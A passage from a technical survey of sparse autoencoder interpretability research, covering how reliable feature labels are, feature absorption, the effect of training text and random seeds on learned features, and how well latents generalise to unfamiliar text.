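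The pets example also shows how the BERT method could make one pattern look like several. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and someone reads its top ten sentences from a dog owners' forum and then from a cat owners' forum. They will find two patterns, "dogs" and "cats", although the label "pets" fits the neuron in both forums. Some of the 2.5 patterns per neuron may similarly be parts of one broader category. It is hard to think of a natural category that covers song meanings, dated events and objects in pockets, but ten sentences per corpus cannot rule one out.

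This objection weakens the claim that BERT's neurons have no stable meaning, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable. Someone who wrote "dogs" after reading the first forum would still be wrong about the second, and most automated labels still come from a few dozen passages in one corpus. Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing a label on data that its writer did not use, but new passages from the first forum would satisfy that rule without revealing the mistake.

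The other objection, a fair one, is that the study concerned neurons and whole-sentence vectors, while today's labels are for SAE latents and single tokens. People built SAEs because neurons respond to mixtures of things, so finding mixtures in neurons is no surprise. A BERT neuron also has a nonzero value on every sentence, so "top ten" is an arbitrary cut, whereas a latent is zero on most text, and the places where it is active form a natural set to describe. And a single vector for a whole sentence mixes its subject, grammar and length. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating the work with vectors for single tokens. They had looked informally at two earlier layers of BERT and thought that the illusion occurred there too, but tests on SAEs are needed to show whether it also occurs with latents.

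### Whether a latent fires on text like its own examples

Before testing whether a label holds in a new corpus, one can run the easier test of whether the latent fires on new text written to closely resemble the passages that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the share of such texts on which it fires.

For each latent, they searched 2 million tokens of web text or the Pile and took 15 passages where it fired, including the ten where it fired most strongly. Each passage was the token on which the latent fired, with ten tokens on each side. GPT-4.1-mini read the passages and wrote ten new ones like them. If the originals mentioned an expensive watermelon and a watermelon-eating record, a new one might describe a watermelon sorbet. The score is the fraction of the ten new passages on which the latent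 fires.

This test deliberately uses no labels, because when text written from a label fails to activate a latent, as in the two cases that He and colleagues reported for SAEExplainer, there is no way to tell from the result whether the label is bad or the latent is unreliable. When Tian's team did try adding automatic labels to the prompt, the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

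The main test used an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. Chance explains few of these 82 cases. If the ten texts used to test each latent are independent, a latent that fires on 90% of look-alike texts would score 0.5 or lower about once in 600 tries. If all 1,347 latents fired at that rate, about two would score that low.

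Annotators checked whether the latents failed to fire because GPT-4.1-mini's texts missed the point of the originals. They compared 62 texts that had failed to fire a latent with passages on which it did fire. The failed texts were mixed with controls, and the annotators did not know which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real passages, nearly the same as the 83% for genuine firing passages, and only one text "unrelated". For those latents, a label that accurately describes the known passages will therefore lead readers to expect firings that do not happen.

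Most latents had high sensitivity, however. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as size increased in all seven SAE designs Tian and colleagues compared. At a given size, it was lower in SAEs with fewer latents active per token.

These averages cover only the easier latents. The team left out any latent that fired in fewer than 15 passages in 2 million tokens, which excluded latents for rare subjects. They also left out any that often stopped firing when they cut its passages short, which excluded latents that depend on something said a page earlier. Together, these filters removed 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% in the million-latent ones.

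Like generative accuracy, sensitivity doesn't measure whether a latent also fires on text unrelated to its label, so the "stop" latent that also fires on "break" in programs could score a perfect 1.0. Although a low score is evidence against any label, a label with a high score may still fail in another corpus.

### Labels from chatbot conversations on other text

Jiang and colleagues ran a more direct test in an appendix to the paper on their toolkit for describing datasets. They used SAEs for two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. As far as they knew, the SAEs had the same design and number of latents, and Goodfire had trained both on the same million chatbot conversations. Goodfire's labels also came from those conversations.

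They applied the latents to 1,000 documents from each of three collections: the Pile, abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. For each collection, they drew 100 latents that fired in more than 10% of its documents. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether each latent's label applied to each document. The F1 score measures how well those classifications match the documents in which the latent fired.

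They did this twice, first with Goodfire's labels, to see whether labels from chat would hold elsewhere, and then with new ones. A language model wrote a new label for each latent from ten documents in the collection where it fired and ten where it did not.

With the old labels, the 70B scores had a similar distribution in all three collections. The 8B scores were also fairly stable, but more spread out. The paper concludes from this that latents are "fairly robust to different domains". With new labels, the two models did about equally well on the Pile and the biology abstracts, but the 70B model had a clearly higher median score on GPT-5's answers, the collection most like the SAEs' training text.

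The result is encouraging for someone who wants to search biology abstracts with labels from chat and cares about average performance. It is weaker evidence that individual labels hold, partly because the scores are spread out. Latents can trade scores, as they did in the detection scores of van der Ben and colleagues, while the average and the distribution stay stable. A wider spread leaves more room for this, so "fairly robust" is least reassuring for the 8B model, which has the widest spread.

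The choice of latents is a bigger problem. Jiang's team drew them separately for each collection, from those that fired in over 10% of its documents. A latent that fired constantly in chats but never on biology therefore could not be in the biology sample, so the test misses one of the main ways a label can fail. It also excludes latents for anything uncommon.

Labels for frequent latents also get higher F1 scores by chance. If a latent fires in a share p of the documents, and its label applies to the same share independently of the firing, then precision, recall and F1 all equal p. Such a label scores 0.1 if p is 10% and 0.6 if p is 60%. A fair comparison of two collections would therefore require knowing how often the sampled latents fired in each.

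An average over latents can also mislead because it weights them all equally. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much of the total firing strength on an input comes from each latent, across hundreds of SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total. In some SAEs they supplied over 30%. The latents with the largest shares were also harder to interpret than the rest, so someone who uses labels to explain what happens on a given input will rely disproportionately on the worse labels.

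In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with "fairly robust". Their retrieval method first picks the latents whose labels resemble the query, then ranks documents by how strongly those latents fire. They relabelled all the latents twice, once from the Pile and once from the chatbot conversations, and retrieval improved on the datasets that resembled the labelling text. The latents fired exactly as before, so the improvement must have come from the labels. This is clear evidence that labels have limited scope, though it concerns the choice of latents for a query and does not show how wrong any single label was.

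Individual queries are harder to interpret. For questions about programming in the Pile, the top latent had the label "The user is asking for mathematical or programming explanations", which clearly comes from chat. Average precision was 0.197, compared with 0.759 for ordinary embeddings. The move away from chat may not fully explain the low score, because some labels were apparently poor even on chat prompts, the kind of text they came from. On those prompts, a query for requests to write fiction led to a latent about users requesting creative writing and scored 0.110, compared with 0.719 for ordinary embeddings.

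### Feature absorption

A label can also fail on familiar text because another latent has taken over some of the cases it describes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this behaviour "feature absorption". The earlier "dog" latent that stops firing on labradors is an example.

The main example is a latent in a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that begin with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A different latent, for the word "short" in its various forms, fires instead.

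The "short" latent carries the missing information. Its direction has a component along "starts with S" about a fifth the size of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for a word's first letter, switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's answer for "short" far more than switching off any other latent did. Switching it off had little effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

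SAE training favors this arrangement for the same reason it produced the "Wikipedia" latent in the previous section. One latent that combines "starts with S" with everything else about "short" has a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents. The "starts with S" latent must then stay off on "short", because otherwise it would add its direction a second time.

A simulation confirmed that the hierarchy, rather than a shortage of latents, causes the problem. It used artificial activations built from four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When feature 1, present in 5% of activations, occurred only together with feature 0, present in about 25%, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. It therefore missed about a fifth of the activations that contained feature 0.

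Chanin and colleagues counted absorption in real SAEs by training a probe for each first letter and looking for tokens that the probe got right but on which the main latents did not fire. A token counted only if a single other latent, pointing partly along the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and a smaller number for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases in which several latents together replace the main one or the main latent fires only weakly. It also covers only spelling, where nearly every word is a special case of a broader category, so it is not a good guide to how often a latent for something like legal language has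 such gaps.

Ordinary scoring rarely reveals the gap. Tests that use only passages where the latent fires leave out those where "short" is the only word that starts with S. Detection also uses passages where the latent doesn't fire, but most passages that contain "short" also contain another word that starts with S, so the latent fires somewhere in them and the label looks right. For the same reason, absorption does less harm in descriptions of whole documents, where one firing anywhere is enough.

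Absorption happens on the SAE's own training text, so it is not a failure to generalise, but the error rate it causes still depends on the text. Suppose the latent for words starting with S misses only "short". If "short" makes up 1% of those words in general web text and 20% in reports on short selling, the error rate will be 1% when measured on web text but 20% on the reports.

Absorption could explain part of the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found. Both problems get worse when the dictionary has more latents and when fewer are active per token. Tian's team describe absorption as a special case of low sensitivity, but they did not test how many of their failures it caused. Chanin and colleagues doubt that adjusting an SAE's size or sparsity will be enough to remove absorption. The later Matryoshka SAE was meant to address the problems of large dictionaries, but in Tian's comparison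 its latents also became less sensitive as the dictionary grew.

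## How the training text decides which features are found

Tests of labels start from a latent already in the dictionary, but omission, the first of the four claims, concerns concepts that have no latent. The Claude 3 Sonnet study left it unclear whether rare concepts were missing because of the SAE's training text or the language model's. To find out, researchers have to keep the language model fixed and train SAEs on different texts.

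### Refusals in web text and in chat logs

In a small preliminary experiment from 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a chatbot model with about half a billion parameters. For one they used the Pile, as a sample of web text, and for the other LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the residual stream at the same middle layer, with 400 million tokens and identical settings. The researchers put the model's chat formatting around both kinds of text, so the web-trained SAE had also seen the special tokens that mark where an instruction ends.

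| Training text | Scoring text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |

On each text, the SAE trained on the other text explained 6 or 7 percentage points less of the variance than the SAE trained on that text, despite using more latents per token. A modest average loss over all tokens can include a large loss on one concept, so the researchers tested a concept they knew the model had.

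Chatbots refuse some requests, and earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. To find this direction, the researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations at the last token of each kind, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This calculation doesn't involve an SAE, so r is a fair standard for comparing the two dictionaries. They then ran the same activations through each SAE and did the subtraction on the rebuilt versions. The decoder's offset cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of the latents' directions $d_i$:

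$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{z}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i$$

The chat-trained SAE reconstructed the refusal direction much more accurately than the web-trained SAE did. To see how many latents each SAE needed, the researchers kept only the k latents with the largest weights, recalculated those weights to best fit the direction, and measured the remaining error. The web-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to get a lower error than the chat-trained SAE got with one.

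The latents with the largest weights also differed in meaning. In the chat-trained SAE, two of the top three fired at the end of harmful requests and the other fired at the end of harmless ones. In the web-trained SAE, only one of the top three was clearly related to the task, and it fired at the end of harmless instructions. Another fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-trained latent closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and seemed to represent harm in general. The researchers explain this with the frequency argument that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains requests for help with it.

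They also trained SAEs on the base model, Qwen before its chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations for web text. For this concept, the choice of text mattered more than the model version.

This is good evidence of omission, because the direction was present in the model all along and only the SAE's training text changed. However, it comes from one very small model and one concept, and the researchers trained only one SAE per condition. A lucky training run is a less likely explanation because another SAE, trained on about 100 million tokens of the instructions without the chatbots' answers, also beat the web-trained SAE at rebuilding the direction.

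### SAEs for a single field

Training on specialist text also produces more specialist latents. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on medical questions and answers and compared them with GemmaScope, the public SAEs that Google trained for the same models on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity.

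Their latents had labels such as "Taste Sensations", "Infectious Mononucleosis" and "Hair Cells in Auditory System". The GemmaScope latents that the paper lists for comparison include ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of "get". The labels in both lists have F1 scores above 0.9. High label scores therefore don't show that a dictionary covers a field, since the label "the term 'often'" can be accurate in a dictionary with no latent for mononucleosis.

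O'Neill and colleagues also examined what the SAEs failed to rebuild. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx + c$$

If an SAE's errors are easy to predict linearly, the SAE has missed structure that simple directions could have captured. The GemmaScope SAEs' errors were easier to predict than the medical SAEs' errors, which suggests that the medical SAEs missed less of this structure. The paper concludes that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its field requires. This goes beyond the evidence, because errors that are small on average can still include the complete loss of one concept.

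The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter. About 183,000 of the 195,000 training examples were multiple-choice questions from one collection of medical entrance exams, and the researchers gave them all a uniform format. Some of the gain may come from learning what exam questions look like. The SAEs also trained on 49 million tokens from a dataset of roughly 50 million, which leaves little unseen text to test them on.

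Better reconstruction of a field doesn't even require new latents, as a small experiment with textbooks showed. The researchers started from a general SAE for Gemma 2B, trained on web text, and had between 1 million and 10 million tokens of textbooks per subject. They compared three ways of using the textbooks:

- continuing to train the general SAE on them
- training a small new SAE on them from scratch
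- training a small new SAE to rebuild only the general SAE's errors on them.

Continued training was one of the two best methods for recovering the model's loss on the textbooks, but it hardly changed the encoder, so the latents fired on the same passages as before and would have received the same labels. The SAE trained on the errors recovered slightly less of the loss, but its latents were rarer in web text and less similar to those of the general SAE. Two raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from also judged its latents more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained from scratch. The researchers tried only one language model and describe their conclusions as tentative. Still, the result means the labels are stronger evidence of new medical concepts than the rise in explained variance on medical text.

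Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, narrowed the training text to a single kind of sentence. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with "Mary". They trained some SAEs on such sentences and others on OpenWebText, a general web collection. They then replaced the activations in the parts of GPT-2 that perform this task with rebuilt ones and calculated

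$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{mean preference for the right name, rebuilt activations}}{\text{mean preference for the right name, original activations}}$$

The preference is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, and it averages about 3.3 in the unaltered model. If it fell to 1.1 with rebuilt activations, the score would be one third.

SAEs scored well when trained on the task sentences but not when trained on general text. Both kinds had latents with clear meanings for the task, but the general SAEs' reconstructions had lost much of what the model needed to choose the right name. Someone who only searched for relevant latents might have missed this and concluded that the general SAEs covered the task.

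Training an SAE on narrow text fills gaps in its dictionary but probably also encourages latents that merge several features. Makelov and colleagues point out that an SAE with about 100,000 latents, far more than any of theirs, could use a separate latent for each combination of two names and a word order. It would reconstruct the sentences almost perfectly with one latent active at a time, but these latents, like the earlier "Wikipedia" latent, would mean little in other text.

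### How much a random seed changes

Two SAEs trained on the same text can learn different features, because training starts from random weights that depend on a number called the seed. A difference between SAEs trained on two corpora is therefore informative about the effect of the text only if it is larger than the difference that a change of seed would make.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the effect of the seed with SAEs that saw the same tokens in the same order. Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in one SAE exactly one partner in the other and makes the total similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. Two latents counted as a shared feature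 only if both pairings put them together and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

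Many latents without a match are easy to interpret. One in the first Pythia SAE fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. So an SAE can miss a concept because of its seed, even if the training text contains enough examples for another SAE to find it.

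One study compared SAEs for GPT-2 Small across random seeds and training corpora, using 73 SAEs in total. For pairs of SAEs with 12,288 latents each, the table shows the share of latents in one SAE whose decoder direction closely matched one in the other. TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories written by language models.

| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
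|---|---|
| Seed only, trained on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed only, trained on TinyStories | 56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

Even SAEs trained on two broad collections, the Pile and RedPajama, had only about half as many matching latents as SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds. The SAEs for different corpora also appear to have used the same seed, which should make them more alike if the seed has any effect. When the SAE's design or the number of active latents changed, 33% to 60% of latents still had a match, more than after any change of corpus. The comparison covered one small model and only two seeds, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the corpus has an effect well beyond chance.

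### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, proposed training SAEs on text that the language model writes itself. They prompted each model with only the token that marks the start of a text and usually generated about 100 million tokens. They suspected that SAEs are unstable partly because outside text contains material the model never learnt to handle, and expected the model's own text to avoid this problem.

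The results support them only in part. For Pythia 2.8B, two seeds shared 29% of their features after training on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions. Pythia had no training in following instructions, so these texts were relatively unfamiliar to it. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, however, the advantage over two of the three collections was only about a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary web text usually did better than the model's own:

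| Language model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb (web text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already familiar to these models and more varied than the samples they generated. Their other measure counts "fake features", latents that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. SAEs trained on the model's own text had a smaller share of fake features in five of seven models. But firing on random tokens doesn't prove that a latent is fake, because a latent for a common word fragment should fire wherever that fragment appears.

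Training on the model's own text also seems unlikely to prevent missing features. A chatbot generating text without a prompt will presumably write few harmful requests, so a dictionary trained on that text could lack a refusal latent for the same reason as the web-trained one.

### Different latents for the same region

A latent that doesn't reappear when an SAE is retrained with a new seed may still describe something real. Suppose some activations are spread evenly over a plane. Three latents that point 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any of these activations with at most two active at a time, and so can the same three rotated by 60 degrees. But no latent in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared features, even though both sets cover the same plane.

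Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in 96 SAEs for GPT-2, each trained from a different seed on a billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

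The unstable latents mattered little individually. Removing some stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which fire less often. Labels of unstable latents were also more likely to describe surface patterns, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% of the labels of stable latents.

As a group, however, the unstable latents were reproducible, in that their directions lay mostly in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space that was similar from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues recreated the effect with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features spread across the whole space and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs found nearly all of the 80 with every seed, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that confining features to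 a few dimensions can produce unstable latents, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

The proportions depend heavily on the type of SAE. JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in the medical study, learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
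| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures help interpret the refusal experiment, which trained only one ReLU SAE for each condition. If ReLU SAEs for Qwen are as stable as those for GPT-2, a different seed would probably not have changed the result. A different division of the same region is also an unlikely explanation, because two latents are enough to rebuild any direction in the plane example, whereas 32 web-trained latents couldn't match one chat-trained latent.

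The low match rates between corpora in GPT-2 Small are harder to interpret because they come from TopK SAEs. Some unmatched latents may divide a shared region differently, while others may represent concepts that appear in only one corpus. Comparing the regions as well as the individual latents would help distinguish these cases.

Longer training doesn't remove the problem. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success when they pooled the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After some further training, it explained almost as much of the variance as an ordinary SAE. This helps someone who wants reliable latents, but it may not help someone looking for missing concepts. A latent for a rare concept that only one seed in twenty finds would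 be among the first discarded, so they should probably examine the discarded latents too.

### How much text an SAE needs

The amount of training text also affects which latents appear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared each with an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. They counted shared features using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The results for Gemma 2 2B are below. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

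| Training tokens | Shared with the 500-million-token SAE, ReLU | Shared with the 500-million-token SAE, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Reconstruction improved much sooner than the individual latents settled. The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens generally recovered nearly as much of the model's loss as the fully trained one, and even 5 million tokens left only a modest gap. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the latents have settled.

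The match rates may even be too high. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). That would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights, and SAEs with different starting weights would probably match less often.

This is a concern for SAEs trained on a single field, where text is often scarce. The medical SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens and the textbook SAEs on 10 million at most. Their latents may be useful for finding concepts, but retraining the SAEs on more text from the same field might produce quite different latents. However, Ghosh and colleagues tested only general web text, and a narrow field may need less text.

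They also varied which activations the SAE saw while keeping the corpus and the number of tokens fixed. One method drew activations at random, and the other repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those already chosen, which favours unusual ones. Random selection gave better reconstruction, but selecting for variety gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. A pattern's frequency in the corpus therefore isn't the only thing that matters, because researchers can change the mix of activations the SAE sees without collecting new text.

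### When a missing feature misleads

In line with Heimersheim's view, one can reply that a missing feature is a gap and not an error. That is right as long as people make claims only about the latents they have. If a latent for surprise helps predict which headlines get clicks, that finding holds even if the dictionary lacks latents for many other properties of headlines.

The gap starts to mislead when someone treats the absence of a firing latent as evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability p that a text involves some concept, and a probability c that the dictionary has a latent for it. If such a latent would always fire on the concept and none fires, the remaining probability is

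$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

With p = 20% and c = 60%, as for the London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, the probability falls to about 9%. For a rarer kind of concept with c = 5%, it falls only to about 19%, so finding no feature provides almost no evidence. An auditor who assumes that the dictionary is complete would put the probability at zero in both cases.

When a dictionary has no latent for a concept, using the closest one can mislead more than finding none. Someone who searches the web-trained Qwen dictionary for refusal, for example, will find the latent for harm in general. If they use it to count refusals, they will also count news reports about bombs and miss refusals of requests that contain no alarming words. This can happen even if the harm latent is labeled accurately, because the dictionary doesn't represent refusal separately.

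Comparisons between datasets have a similar weakness. If one chatbot refuses more often than another and the SAE has no latent for refusal, the list of differences may omit refusal but include small differences in punctuation. A reader could then conclude that the two chatbots differ mainly in style.

The refusal experiment suggests a quick check for concepts that researchers already have in mind. They can collect a few dozen examples with and without the concept, subtract the average activations, and see whether a few latents can reconstruct the difference. If they can't, failing to find the concept with that SAE is little evidence that the model lacks it. The check doesn't help with concepts nobody has thought of, which are the ones SAEs are supposed to reveal. For those, the best researchers can do is train more SAEs with different seeds and texts and look for new features.

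## Whether a feature detects the same concept in unfamiliar text

A latent that detects a concept in one kind of text may miss it in another. To test this, researchers choose a concept in advance and collect examples with and without it. They find the latents that best separate the examples in one dataset, then measure how well those latents separate examples in other datasets. They also train a probe on the same examples for comparison, because if the probe fails too, the SAE may not be the cause.

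### Answerable and unanswerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran this test on answerability, meaning whether there is enough information to answer a question. They chose this concept because it takes a different form in each subject. They used a version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions, with Google's public SAEs of 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31.

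They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a standard collection of passages and questions, to search for latents. For each latent, they fitted a simple rule that predicts whether a question can be answered from the latent's score on the last token. They mostly used the raw score, before the SAE sets weak scores to zero, because more latents were informative that way. The table gives the results for layer 31.

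| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Best latents found on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, new questions | The passage does not contain the answer | About 80% accuracy |
| IDK, short questions in the same style | The sentence mentions an arrest but not where it took place | A few matched the probe |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | The passage comes from a different but similar question | Poor |
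| Equations | The sum needs t, but only n and u have values | Several did well |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of a person with an invented name | A few did fairly well |

The probe, which weighs every entry of the activation, reached about 90% on new SQuAD questions. On the other datasets it was as erratic as the latents, doing well on the equations and badly on the celebrities, where a few latents did better. At layer 20, latents and probes were generally worse, and nearly all of them failed on the celebrities. When Heindrich and colleagues searched for latents and trained probes on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, many results were much worse.

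Ten probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD questions pointed in very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Small differences in direction that barely affect accuracy on SQuAD can therefore change it a lot on other datasets, and poor transfer is not limited to SAEs. Five rewordings of the SQuAD instructions made little difference to latents or probes, so the prompt's wording was not the cause of the poor transfer.

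Heindrich and colleagues found a latent with over 80% accuracy for every dataset when they searched each one separately. Chance does not explain this, because the best of 131,000 random classifiers would be right on only about 60% of the 484 questions in IDK, the smallest dataset. At layer 20, the accurate latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities were not the ones that the SQuAD search had picked.

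Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good answerability latents exist but the standard search fails to find them. Alternatively, the dictionary may have no general latent for answerability, only latents for things that coincide with it in one dataset. A latent for famous actors would separate the celebrity questions, and one for a letter that has already appeared would separate the equations, but neither would help on SQuAD. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that special latents for knowledge about celebrities explain part of their results. Deciding between the two explanations would require testing the best latent from each dataset on all the others, which they did only for SQuAD and BoolQ.

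If answerability is spread over several narrow latents, a combination of them might work better. Heindrich and colleagues tried groups of up to five. The groups did better than single latents on SQuAD but gave little or no gain over the best single latent on the other datasets. This would be expected if the search only adds latents that are useful on SQuAD.

### Latents compared with raw activations

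Earlier comparisons had given mixed results. Heindrich and colleagues describe a 2024 study at Anthropic that used latents to detect text about biological weapons. The latents were competitive with probes and in some settings worked well in other languages, but they were more brittle. A mismatch in format between the texts used for the language model, the SAE and the classifier could reduce accuracy. Specific words largely identify text about weapons, so this concept probably transfers more easily than answerability.

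According to Heindrich and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that latents helped when the training set was very small or contained errors, with no clear winner on other languages. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites the same group's second comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), as evidence that probes on raw activations beat SAEs at classifying out-of-distribution text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (2025). According to *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026), they found that probes trained on latents failed to generalise and did worse than probes trained on activations.

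This is disappointing, because there was a reason to expect the opposite. A probe that uses a few latents depends on few inputs, and the theorem by Aaronson and colleagues favours such rules. But an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they may lose some of what it has. Using few inputs is an advantage only if the latents correspond to variables that keep their meaning in new text.

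### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that SAEs fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. Their example compresses three variables, at most two of which are active at once, into two dimensions. In the training data, the first variable appears with the second, and the second with the third, but the first never appears with the third. The task is to tell whether the first variable is above 0.5.

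Suppose the variables range from 0 to 1 and the model stores them along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that checks whether the first entry of the activation is above 0.5 is always right on the training combinations:

| Combination | Variables | Activation | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (0.9, 0.6, 0) | (0.9, 0.6) | Yes | Yes |
| Training | (0, 0.9, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.3) | No | No |
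| Held out | (0.9, 0, 0.6) | (0.3, −0.6) | No | Yes |

The third variable lowers the first entry of the activation. This did not reduce the probe's accuracy in training, where the third variable never occurred with the first. If both variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the held-out combination, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which the first variable is above 0.5. No other straight boundary does better on all three combinations, because the true boundary bends where the third variable appears.

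An SAE's encoder can make the same mistake even if its decoder has all three directions right. Suppose a latent for the first variable depends only on the first entry of the activation. It returns the right strength on both training combinations, but on the held-out activation (0.3, −0.6) it returns 0.3 instead of 0.9.

Sparse coding, the older technique behind SAEs, has no trained encoder. Given a dictionary W, it searches afresh for the strengths h that best explain each activation y:

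$$\min_h \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Wh\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

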